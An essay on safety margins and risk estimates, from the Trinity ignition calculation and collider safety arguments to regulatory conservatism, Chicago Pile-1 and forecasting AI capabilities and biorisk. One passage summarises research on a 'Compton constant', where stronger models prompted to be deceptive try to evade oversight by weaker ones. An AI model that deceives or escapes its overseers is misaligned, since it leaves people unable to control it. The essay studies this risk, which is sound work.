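The physicists admitted that their calculation left a distant possibility that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. Because their argument was complex and had little experimental support, they thought more work was highly desirable. No value of the safety factor could have settled these doubts, because the factor described only the kind of burning they had modelled.

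In October 1945, Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts at Trinity. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory returned to the question in 1979 and found that neither the air nor the sea could sustain such a reaction. Igniting the sea would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium as the real one.

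### "Three in a million"

According to the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, said he would have stopped the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was supposedly slightly less. Buck wrote about their conversation in 1959, and AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes her account. Many accounts give Compton's limit as the scientists' estimate.

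Bethe denied in 1976 that anyone had calculated such a probability, and said that ignition was "simply impossible". He had been more careful with the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee, telling it that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. LA-602 supports his denial to some extent, because it gives a ratio of energy losses to gains, 1.6, and no probability. Turning that ratio into a probability would have required an estimate of how wrong the inputs might be.

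AI Impacts thinks Compton probably did set the limit, because he never disputed Buck's article in the three years he lived after it appeared. That is reasonable evidence that he had a limit in mind, but much weaker evidence that a calculation produced a number just below it.

Later writers have changed the number. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives the figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵, or thirty in a million. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives it as "one in three million". The first figure is 90 times the second, and neither matches Buck's.

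### Colliders and the end of the world

In 1999, press reports led some people to fear that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might destroy the Earth. One concern was strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might turn any ordinary matter they touched into more matter like themselves, until no ordinary matter was left.

Physicists replied that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Moon without destroying it, even though many of them have more energy than any collider can produce. But a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving very fast and might pass through without reacting, while one made by two beams meeting head-on in a collider could be almost at rest.

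Dar, De Rújula and colleagues used cosmic rays that collide with each other in space to estimate the collider's risk. Any strangelets from those collisions would slow down, end up inside new stars and destroy them, so astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. They concluded that the risk was below two in a billion for each year the collider ran. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. An error would leave the two in a billion limit unsupported, though it would not necessarily mean that the collider was dangerous.

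In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the general argument from survival. Survivors would see an intact Earth and Moon even if such disasters were common, because nobody would be alive to observe a destroyed planet. They corrected for this using the rate at which planets form. If disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their new bound on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year. By then the collider had been running for five years on a flawed safety argument, although the correction did not change the argument's conclusion.

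Physicists also disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. Dar and colleagues called their bound safe. Adrian Kent pointed out that the bound allowed an average of 120 deaths over ten years, and that nobody would permit an experiment certain to kill 120 people. AI Impacts reports that he proposed limiting the risk to one in a quadrillion per year, even without counting future generations. A single argument could hardly ever show that a risk is that low. If the argument had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion.

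For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, the main fear was black holes. Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave three arguments that the collider was safe:

- Several physical theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
- If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth is still here.
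- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails, but they did not think it was enough. If the collider could kill 6.5 billion people and society would accept an average of 1,000 deaths, the total chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety case were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

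The Large Hadron Collider has since run for years without harm. This is weak evidence about whether Ord and colleagues were right to ask for more work, because an experiment with a one in a million chance of disaster would almost certainly have run without harm too.

### What helps when a larger margin does not

Suppose a wider margin reduces the calculated risk in the first safety report from one in a billion to one in a trillion. The total risk falls by only about 0.1%, because almost all of it came from the possibility of a flaw.

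If the theory leaves out a process, a larger margin can still help as long as that process affects the quantity the margin covers and the effect isn't too large. At Castle Bravo, the aircraft distances allowed for a larger yield, whatever the cause, but the fallout margins didn't help because the forecast was wrong about where the dust began.

A second argument can protect against a flaw in the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and the two are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand when all the arguments are flawed, adding the second argument reduces the risk from flawed arguments from one in a million to one in a billion.

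Shared assumptions can remove most of the benefit of having several arguments. Suppose each argument has a one in a thousand chance of failing, and a tenth of that chance comes from an assumption they all share. If the assumption is false, they all fail together, so the chance of this happening is at least one in ten thousand, however many arguments there are.

| Number of arguments | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a shared assumption |
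|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in 10,000 |

The third argument adds almost nothing in the last column. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction is a real example of this problem, because it used part of the Brookhaven analysis and would share any mistake in that part. Even separate arguments help little if each is likely to fail, as all three kinds of test did with TGN1412.

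Evidence from nature is valuable because we can use it without knowing every way that something could go wrong. If cosmic rays have harmlessly produced the same collisions billions of times, that is evidence against dangers nobody has thought of as well as those in the model. The natural collisions must be similar enough to the artificial ones, which is why physicists had to consider how fast a strangelet would be moving.

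People can also look for flaws in the theory. Ord and colleagues suggest that other scientists repeat the calculations independently, and that a "red team" try to show that the experiment is dangerous while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively. Where a theory also predicts smaller, more frequent accidents, researchers can compare those predictions with the accident record. Ord and colleagues believe such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, but they give no data for this. A search that finds no flaws is reassuring only if the searchers were competent and wanted to find one.

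### Could this argument stop every experiment?

The least certain number in the formula is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for the collider. In the first example, changing it from one in a million to one in ten raises the total risk from two in a billion to one in 10,000. A critic could therefore get almost any total by choosing a suitable guess.

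They reply by working backwards, as they did for the collider, and asking how low the number must be for the experiment to be acceptable. Those who want to go ahead then have to defend that value. This is useful, but it doesn't measure the risk. A flaw in a safety argument also doesn't make the danger likely. It leaves people with roughly the estimate they would have had without the argument, which for most feared disasters would already be low.

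When the calculated risk is one in a billion, doubt about the argument behind it raises the total estimate, because almost any other estimate would be higher. This answers another objection, that extra uncertainty could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree that the objection is true in general.

Ord and colleagues argue that the method still allows ordinary actions such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that they won't destroy the world. Nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could cause a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. This argument works for the pencil but helps less with a new experiment when somebody has proposed a far-fetched way it could cause a disaster. People then have to decide whether the proposal is plausible enough to count, and consider what they would lose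 by not doing the experiment.

Their argument for raising the estimate from one in a billion to one in a million could also be wrong. They suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, in which case the original estimate should stand. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million still brings the average to about one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate.

### Castle Bravo and the "Compton constant" in AI

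In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) applies the Castle Bravo example to AI. He compares the lithium-7 error with the nitrogen calculation and is glad that the nitrogen calculation was the one physicists got right. He describes the lithium reaction as a danger "latent in nature" that existed whether or not anyone expected it. He fears that a superintelligent AI, one far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would uncover such dangers much faster than societies could build defences. He thinks making the AI obedient would not be enough, because the dangers would come from what people could do with its discoveries.

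The comparison shows that excellent scientists can miss a deadly process, but two calculations can't show how often this happens. There is also more reason to trust the nitrogen result, because the physicists studying the atmosphere assumed that nitrogen would react about as readily as it could, while Bravo's designers relied on lithium-7 contributing little. Nielsen describes his graphs of technological danger as heuristic rather than rigorous.

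Engels, Tegmark and colleagues propose calculating a "Compton constant", the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. They tested AI models in games where a weaker model tries to oversee a stronger one. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating, they estimated that oversight would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game. They acknowledge that the games are simplified and that they had to prompt the models to be deceptive, and they hope more realistic tests will give a usable estimate.

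The risk builds up if the same gamble is repeated. With a 1% chance of losing control each time, the chance of still having control falls to about half after 69 rounds.

A calculated Compton constant would still be only P(X|A), the probability of losing control if the theory of oversight is sound. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and a 10% chance of losing control if it is. The total risk is then at least 1%, however small the calculated constant is.

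## When is a larger margin the wrong answer?

Extra caution costs money, and it can also make people less safe. A regulator who spends years on a chemical that may be harmless has less time for one that is certainly killing people.

In the 1980s, US agencies usually handled uncertainty about cancer-causing chemicals by choosing the assumptions that gave the highest plausible risk. As Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), this directs effort towards the risks people understand least, because the less people know about a risk, the further its upper bound is above the best estimate. Estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100, whereas analysts considered two estimates of the lives air bags would save far apart if they differed by a factor of two.

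Suppose chemical A is really twice as dangerous as chemical B, but an agency overestimates A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. The agency restricts B, manufacturers switch to A, and more people get cancer.

Nichols and Zeckhauser want regulators to use the average of the possible risks, weighted by how likely each is. In one of their examples, the first of two chemicals gives one person in 10,000 cancer each year. The second has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of giving one in 1,000 people cancer, an average of one in 20,000. An agency that looks only at the upper bound of the risk will choose the first chemical, which is twice as dangerous on average. The weakness of averaging is that experts often have to estimate probabilities like the 5% from judgement, and they tend to be overconfident.

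The US workplace safety agency replied in a letter, *Risk Assessment at OSHA*, that it already used best estimates rather than upper bounds. Finkel replied at greater length in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989). He agreed that uneven caution can send money to the smaller risk, but doubted that the estimates were too high overall, because they left out whole sources of danger. For example, they treated everyone as equally susceptible to cancer, while he tentatively estimated that 5% of people are about 25 times as susceptible as the average person. Correcting an overly cautious assumption can make the total less accurate if the calculation still omits another danger.

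Early evidence seemed to favour the critics. Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* reported that every reassessment proposed so far had lowered the risk figure, generally by about a factor of 10. Finkel thought these reassessments might be a biased sample, because the agencies relied mainly on industry for new data about particular chemicals.

### Five cautious guesses multiplied together

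Analysts often calculate a risk by multiplying several uncertain numbers, such as how much of a chemical a factory emits, how much of it people breathe in, and how much cancer each unit causes. If an analyst doubles each of five such numbers to be safe, the result is 32 times too high. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) also calls this effect "creeping safety".

Suppose the five inputs are independent and lognormal with equal spreads, and the analyst sets each at its 95th percentile. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding, and each input is 1.645 standard deviations above its median. Their sum is therefore 5 × 1.645, or 8.2, of those standard deviations above its own median. But high and low errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √5, or 2.24, times that of one input. Dividing 8.2 by 2.24 puts the estimate 3.68 standard deviations above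 the median, at about the 99.99th percentile. The analyst has unintentionally produced an estimate with about a one in 8,500 chance of being too low.

If the typical spread of each input is a factor of 2, the stacked estimate is about 300 times the middle value, while the true 95th percentile of the product is only 13 times that value. An analyst who wanted 95% confidence overall would set each input at about its 77th percentile.

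*The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* criticises the US programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. The Environmental Protection Agency had set an acceptable level of risk, then issued guidelines for calculating risk that led to much stricter clean-ups than that level required. It's better to calculate the full range of possible values for the final risk and choose a percentile once, at the end. In one example from the agency's later guidance, *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), the 95% confidence applies to the final risk.

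Some critics exaggerated the problem by multiplying five 5% chances together and concluding that the estimate had only a one in 3 million chance of being too low. Finkel pointed out that this counts only the cases in which all five inputs are too low at once, but a single input that is far too low can be enough to make the estimate too low. The one in 8,500 figure allows for this, but it still depends on the inputs being independent. If the five errors were perfectly correlated, the stacked estimate would be only at the 95th percentile.

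Even a high percentile can be below the average risk. If a chemical has a 96% chance of killing nobody and a 4% chance of killing 1,000 people, the average is 40 deaths but the 95th percentile is zero. In Finkel's example, three inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 100, and combining their 90th percentiles gives an estimate barely above the average. When the uncertainty is this wide, using the average, as Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend, can require more caution than using the 95th percentile.

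### Precaution on both sides

Precaution can also create risks. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, considers the principle's strong form, that governments should regulate whenever harm is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Long trials protect patients from bad drugs but keep good drugs from others who need them, and a country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal. Applying the strong form to every risk would rule out every option, including doing nothing. Huber, in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, had also warned that regulation can block changes that would make people safer.

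Sunstein accepts the weaker idea that a government may act before it is certain of harm. His argument is a weak objection to building a stronger road bridge, which requires little besides extra steel, but it matters more when keeping a margin means withholding something that would save lives.

He also makes exceptions for irreversible and catastrophic harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Suppose a mine would earn a town $10 million but has a 2% chance of poisoning its only spring forever, a loss of $200 million. Digging now gains $6 million on average. If the town can delay the mine and learn for certain whether it would poison the spring, and this costs $2 million in total, the average gain rises to $7.8 million. But if the town could clean a poisoned spring for $50 million,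 digging now would gain $9 million on average, which is more than it would gain by waiting.

Averages are a poor guide when ruin is possible, because nobody can make up the loss later. A gambler who repeatedly stakes everything on a 60% chance of doubling the money makes a bet that is favorable on average each time. After ten rounds the average result is about six times the original stake, but there is a 99.4% chance that the gambler has nothing.

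Nichols and Zeckhauser doubted that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. They may be right, but a disaster that destroyed a whole society would also destroy its chance to recover. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, adds that people sometimes underrate catastrophic losses, and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Still, precautions can also cause irreversible harm, as when patients die waiting for a drug that would have worked.

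### Twenty-five safe years

A large margin can shrink over time. Suppose the road bridge, which has a 5% chance of weak steel that would lower its limit from 30 tonnes to 20, stands for 25 years without trouble. Even a weak bridge would have an 86% chance of doing that, so the safe years reduce the chance of weak steel only from 5% to 4.3%. But the road authority may decide that the bridge is stronger than it needs to be and let the heaviest yearly load double to an average of 20 tonnes. If the steel is weak, the load will now exceed the bridge's limit in about half of all years.

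A good record can justify a smaller margin if people have measured how close they came to the limit and understand why they came that close. The Army Air Corps had such measurements for its aircraft, but shuttle officials did not understand the damage to the O-rings.

Alarms lose their effect in a similar way. If the steel is sound, only about one in 22,000 alarms from a barrier set at 20 tonnes will stop a lorry too heavy for the bridge. Drivers may conclude that the barrier is a nuisance, even though every alarm would be real if the steel were weak. A trigger set well below the limit will produce many alarms that look false afterwards. Nichols and Zeckhauser expected officials to start discounting risk estimates once they learned that analysts always inflated them. An official who divides every estimate by ten will also divide those that weren't inflated.

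Competition adds to the pressure to reduce safety margins. A manufacturer that reduced an aircraft's safety factor would have a lighter aircraft immediately, while the extra accidents might not happen for years. More careful rivals would lose customers in the meantime unless the law required everyone to keep the same factor. AI developers who pause work on a model face similar pressure from those who don't.

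### Fifty-seven layers

The main alternative to a wide margin is to approach the limit in small steps and measure after each one. Enrico Fermi's team did this in the autumn of 1942, when they built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, under the stands of a university stadium. It was a stack of graphite bricks, many holding lumps of uranium.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Below 1, every chain dies out, but the chains get longer as the factor rises. One stray neutron leads to a total of 10 neutrons at a factor of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. At a factor of 1 the reaction sustains itself, and the pile is critical. A bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so each new layer raised the factor.

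The team needed to know which layer would make the pile critical before they laid it. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) explains that they left a piece of indium foil near the centre each night and measured its radioactivity in the morning. These readings were hard to extrapolate because they rose ever more steeply. Fermi therefore divided the square of the pile's effective radius by each reading. The result falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the critical layer.

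| Layers built | Foil reading (counts per minute) | Radius squared divided by reading | Critical layer, by straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

The last column shows where a straight line through each row and the one above it reaches zero. Fermi plotted all the measurements as a curve, which reached zero at about layer 56. The early straight-line forecasts are too low, which is the safe direction, and they improve as the pile gets closer to critical.

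The design forecast was much worse. According to the United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The designers had planned a large pile to make sure it would work. This margin guarded against failing to start the reaction, but it made a runaway reaction more likely if the team built the whole pile without measuring. The team stopped at layer 57, where the multiplication factor was 1.0006 with all the neutron absorbers out. A rough calculation from Fermi's figures suggests that the full sphere would have reached about 1.008.

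The difference matters because of delayed neutrons. Most neutrons come out the moment an atom splits, but fewer than 1% come out of the fragments seconds later. At 1.0006 the reaction could not grow without these late neutrons, so it doubled only about once a minute. If every neutron had come out at once, it would have doubled roughly every second. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that delayed neutrons stop limiting the reaction this way about 0.65% above critical, where it can grow without them. The team went less than a tenth of the way to that point, but the full sphere might have passed it.

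The team also had strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, and any one strip was enough to stop the reaction. They put the strips in well before the critical layer and took them out once a day to measure. On 2 December they drew the last one out in stages, and each time the neutron count rose and then levelled off. *Time Out for Lunch*, an account of the day, describes how Fermi asked for the strip to come out one more foot and predicted, "It will not level off." The count kept rising, and the safety rods stopped the reaction at about half a watt. Ten days later the team ran the pile at 200 watts, but went no higher because of the radiation outside the building.

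### When small steps are enough

Small steps can replace a wide margin only if the response to each step is gradual, people can measure that response faster than it grows, and they can reverse the step.

The pile responded gradually because each layer changed the multiplication factor by a small amount, but the mountainside at Vajont crept for three years and then collapsed suddenly, when lowering the water could no longer stop it.

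If the danger doubles every *T* seconds and people need *D* seconds to notice and stop it, it grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*) before they succeed. With a response time of ten seconds, the danger grows by 12% if it doubles every minute, and about a thousandfold if it doubles every second. Small steps therefore still need a margin, but it only has to cover the next step and the growth during the delay. If a chemical causes cancer 20 years after exposure, a regulator could take many steps before seeing the result of the first.

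Fermi's team could reverse a step by pushing a strip back in. Doctors can't remove a drug like TGN1412 from a volunteer, so treating one person at a time does not protect the first volunteer. AI developers who test a model at fixed intervals during training can stop or go back to an earlier version, as long as the tests detect the danger before the model does harm.

The strongest objection to using Chicago Pile-1 as a model is that Fermi already understood the physics. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* argues that his understanding prevented a disaster, since the project had few of the usual safety measures. It had no containment building, and the planned site outside the city wasn't ready. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says the team chose the stadium after Fermi gave assurances that an accident was very unlikely. A man stood by with an axe to cut the rope holding an emergency rod. Argonne National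 Laboratory quotes him as later saying he "felt silly as hell", because everyone knew the science was right.

They could have been wrong. On the day, the reaction grew about 16,000-fold in 28 minutes, according to the *Tale*. If some unknown effect, like that of the lithium-7 at Castle Bravo, had raised the multiplication factor to 1.02 as the neutrons increased, nobody could have put the cadmium back in time.

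Fermi's measurements corrected a large error in the forecast height of the pile, so the theory alone would not have been enough. But the theory explained which ratio to plot, why it would fall to zero, and how quickly the reaction would grow after that. The *Tale* argues that AI researchers are very far from having a theory this good. Without one, somebody could have measured the pile after every layer up to the 55th and still expected the reading to level off at the 57th.

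## How well can an AI model's capabilities be forecast before release?

AI developers have one forecast that resembles the ratio Fermi plotted for his pile. Before they train a large language model, they can estimate from much smaller models how well it will predict text. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it could help someone break into a bank or grow a virus. This requires forecasting the model's average prediction error from the computation used in training, then its test scores from that error, and then real-world harm from those scores. The first forecast is often very accurate. The second is accurate for some tests but not others, and the third has no formula and relies entirely on expert judgement.

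### From computation to loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Researchers call its average error the loss. If the model gave a probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log *p*. The loss is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 50%, and 4.6 for one given 1%.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast the loss of its new model, GPT-4. It trained smaller models by the same methods, using thousands of times less computation, and fitted the curve

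loss = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *C* is the training computation, *b* is negative, and *c* is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main training run began, without using any early results from it. It measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. By its account the curve predicted the final loss very accurately. Outsiders can't repeat the check, because the report withholds the model's size and the computation used. A company also has more reason to publish a forecast that worked than one that failed.

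Extrapolating by a factor of thousands works better for a model's loss than it did for the fallout calculations for Castle Bravo, where it was one of the problems, because the loss changes so slowly. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation removes 10% of the remaining loss that computation can remove. After a ten-thousandfold increase, 66% of that loss is left. If the true rate is 11%, then 63% is left. An error of about a tenth in the rate therefore puts the forecast off by only about 4%.

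### From loss to test scores

A small improvement in a model's predictions can greatly change what it can do. Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right. If each step independently has a 90% chance of success, the model completes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 95% it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. If the true rate is 99% per step but a forecaster expects 98%, the forecast for the whole task will be 36%, which is too low by a factor of 1.7.

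OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at least 1,000 times less computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done, and registered its forecasts before training ended. Most were close, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

The method works only for problems that every model in the comparison solves at least once, given enough attempts, because scores of zero provide no trend to extrapolate. This seriously limits its use for safety, since a dangerous ability may well be one that small models never show.

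Other scores changed direction. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Among earlier models, the larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly forecast a further decline.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend only on whether a model gives the right answer a higher probability than every wrong one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability that the small model does, but it gets the question wrong and the small model gets it right.

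In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in five families of open models and twelve multiple-choice tests. For each question, they checked how closely the results followed training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the raw probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they compared the right answer with the wrong ones. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, which takes account of how much probability the model gave each answer, did not restore it.

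One suggestion is that researchers might learn to forecast a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. That could work for a published multiple-choice test, which lists the possible answers, but there is no such list when somebody uses a model to attack a computer network.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

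Results also depended on the details of the experiment. On Commonsense QA, scores moved up and down in one study and followed a clean curve in another, although both had trained models on some of the same text. The studies differed in model design and the number of answer choices, among other things. Lourie and colleagues also found that measuring the loss on a different collection of text could reverse which training data seemed better for a task.

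The 39% figure is not the share of forecasts that would come true, because a noisy trend may still allow a rough forecast, and sometimes the trend is missing only because the models are too alike. On BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, one study found no trend, but the other found one using models that covered a wider range of losses. Still, a developer with a new test for a dangerous ability doesn't know in advance whether scores on it will follow a trend.

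### Better forecasts over shorter distances

Some later results are more encouraging. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this work and calls the record mixed, but cites evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they learned from the same data, even when their size and design differ. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a stronger result. Its runs with several model sizes and several strategies for expanding the training data all fell on a single curve when plotted against loss.

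To get those curves, however, the researchers had to change what they measured. Small models score close to chance on tests such as HumanEval, so they measured how well each model predicted the text of a correct answer. A model can assign a higher probability to a correct answer without being able to produce it. They also averaged the scores from five of the easier tests, which lets some of the irregularities cancel out. A smooth average over many subjects could hide a jump in virology, so a developer worried about virology needs a forecast for that subject.

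Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast test scores instead of looking for the right curve. They trained it on 144 runs of small language models, with scores on 66 tests recorded during each run. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network forecast the remaining scores with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The usual S-shaped curve had an average error of 3.6 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. The curve's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on near-repeats of runs it had already been fitted to.

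The network's uncertainty ranges were also well calibrated. Those meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained 77.6%, a much closer match than the physicists and energy forecasters in Shlyakhter's records achieved.

But forecasting the end of a run from a fifth of the way through means extrapolating over only a fivefold increase in computation, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores covered at least a thousandfold increase. Some of the scores also hardly changed. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, always guessing the average score from earlier runs would have given an error of only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. Small errors on tests where scores barely change are weak evidence that anyone could forecast a jump.

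All of these methods also cover only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further and may connect it to tools. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about as well on multiple-choice exam questions before this further training as after it, but what happens after pretraining has mattered more since then. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, typically improved the scores of two newer models. A forecast based on pretraining loss does not include that gain.

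### Five years late on virology

Experts can forecast test scores directly. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in general forecasting. One question was when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median answer was after 2030.

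OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, only months after the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, nearly twice the 22.1% average of expert virologists who answered questions in their own specialities with internet access.

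Programming forecasts were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave a median forecast of 14% for the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems for the third quarter of 2025. Models may do worse on later sets of problems, but the final result used to judge the forecast cannot be lower than 33%. The institute's earlier work had found that forecasters also tended to underestimate progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In the nine months to spring 2026, the panel adjusted somewhat by raising its expectations of AI's impact, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

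The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had to revise its estimate of how quickly models are improving at hacking. It measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert. It first estimated that the length of task models could complete doubled every 8 months. It later shortened this to 4.7 months, and by May 2026 newer models had exceeded the faster trend too.

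After a year, tasks would be 2.8 times as long with a doubling time of 8 months and 5.9 times as long with a doubling time of 4.7 months. If the faster rate proved correct, a plan based on the slower one would underestimate task length by a factor of about 2 after one year and more than 4 after two.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI systems rapidly taking over AI research. When the group later graded its predictions, it found that progress had been slower than forecast. The scenario was too ambitious to be a typical forecast, but it shows that forecasters can also overestimate AI progress.

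### Five successes without AI, four with it

A randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 tested something closer to real harm. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory with all the materials they needed but very little instruction. Their three main tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus called AAV by inserting DNA into human cells. All the novices could use the internet, and half could also use several language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

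In the internet-only group, five people (6.6%) completed all three tasks, compared with four (5.2%) in the group with language models. The difference was not statistically significant.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe how 77 people forecast the results before they came in. The median forecasts were 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with language models. The virologists did worst, forecasting 30% and 40%. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, expected 8% and 16%, which was closer but still too high for the group with language models. The groups of forecasters were small, so the ranking is only suggestive.

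Four successes against five are too few to estimate the effect of the language models precisely. A rough 95% range runs from a success rate about 9 percentage points lower to one 6 points higher. That rules out the 15-point gain implied by the median forecasts, but not a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10%. The models were also more than a year old by October 2026, and later ones may be more useful in a laboratory.

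| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI would match the top virology team | After 2030 | By April 2025 | At least five years too late |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% | At least 33% | Error ratio of 2.4 or more |
| Time for the length of hacking tasks to double | 8 months, then 4.7 | Faster still by May 2026 | Too slow both times |
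| Pace of progress in *AI 2027* | Very fast | Slower | Too fast |
| Novices completing all lab tasks, internet only | 12% | 6.6% | Error ratio of 0.55 |
| Novices completing all lab tasks, with language models | 27% | 5.2% | Error ratio of 0.19 |

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the tests and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. The table has only a few rows, and people are more likely to write about forecasts that failed, as with dams and drug trials. But the combination is plausible. A model only has to answer questions on the virology test, while a novice who has the right answer still has to notice that the cells look unhealthy and keep the equipment sterile for weeks.

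### From a score to an epidemic

In the biorisk survey, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% a year if AI matched the top virology team.

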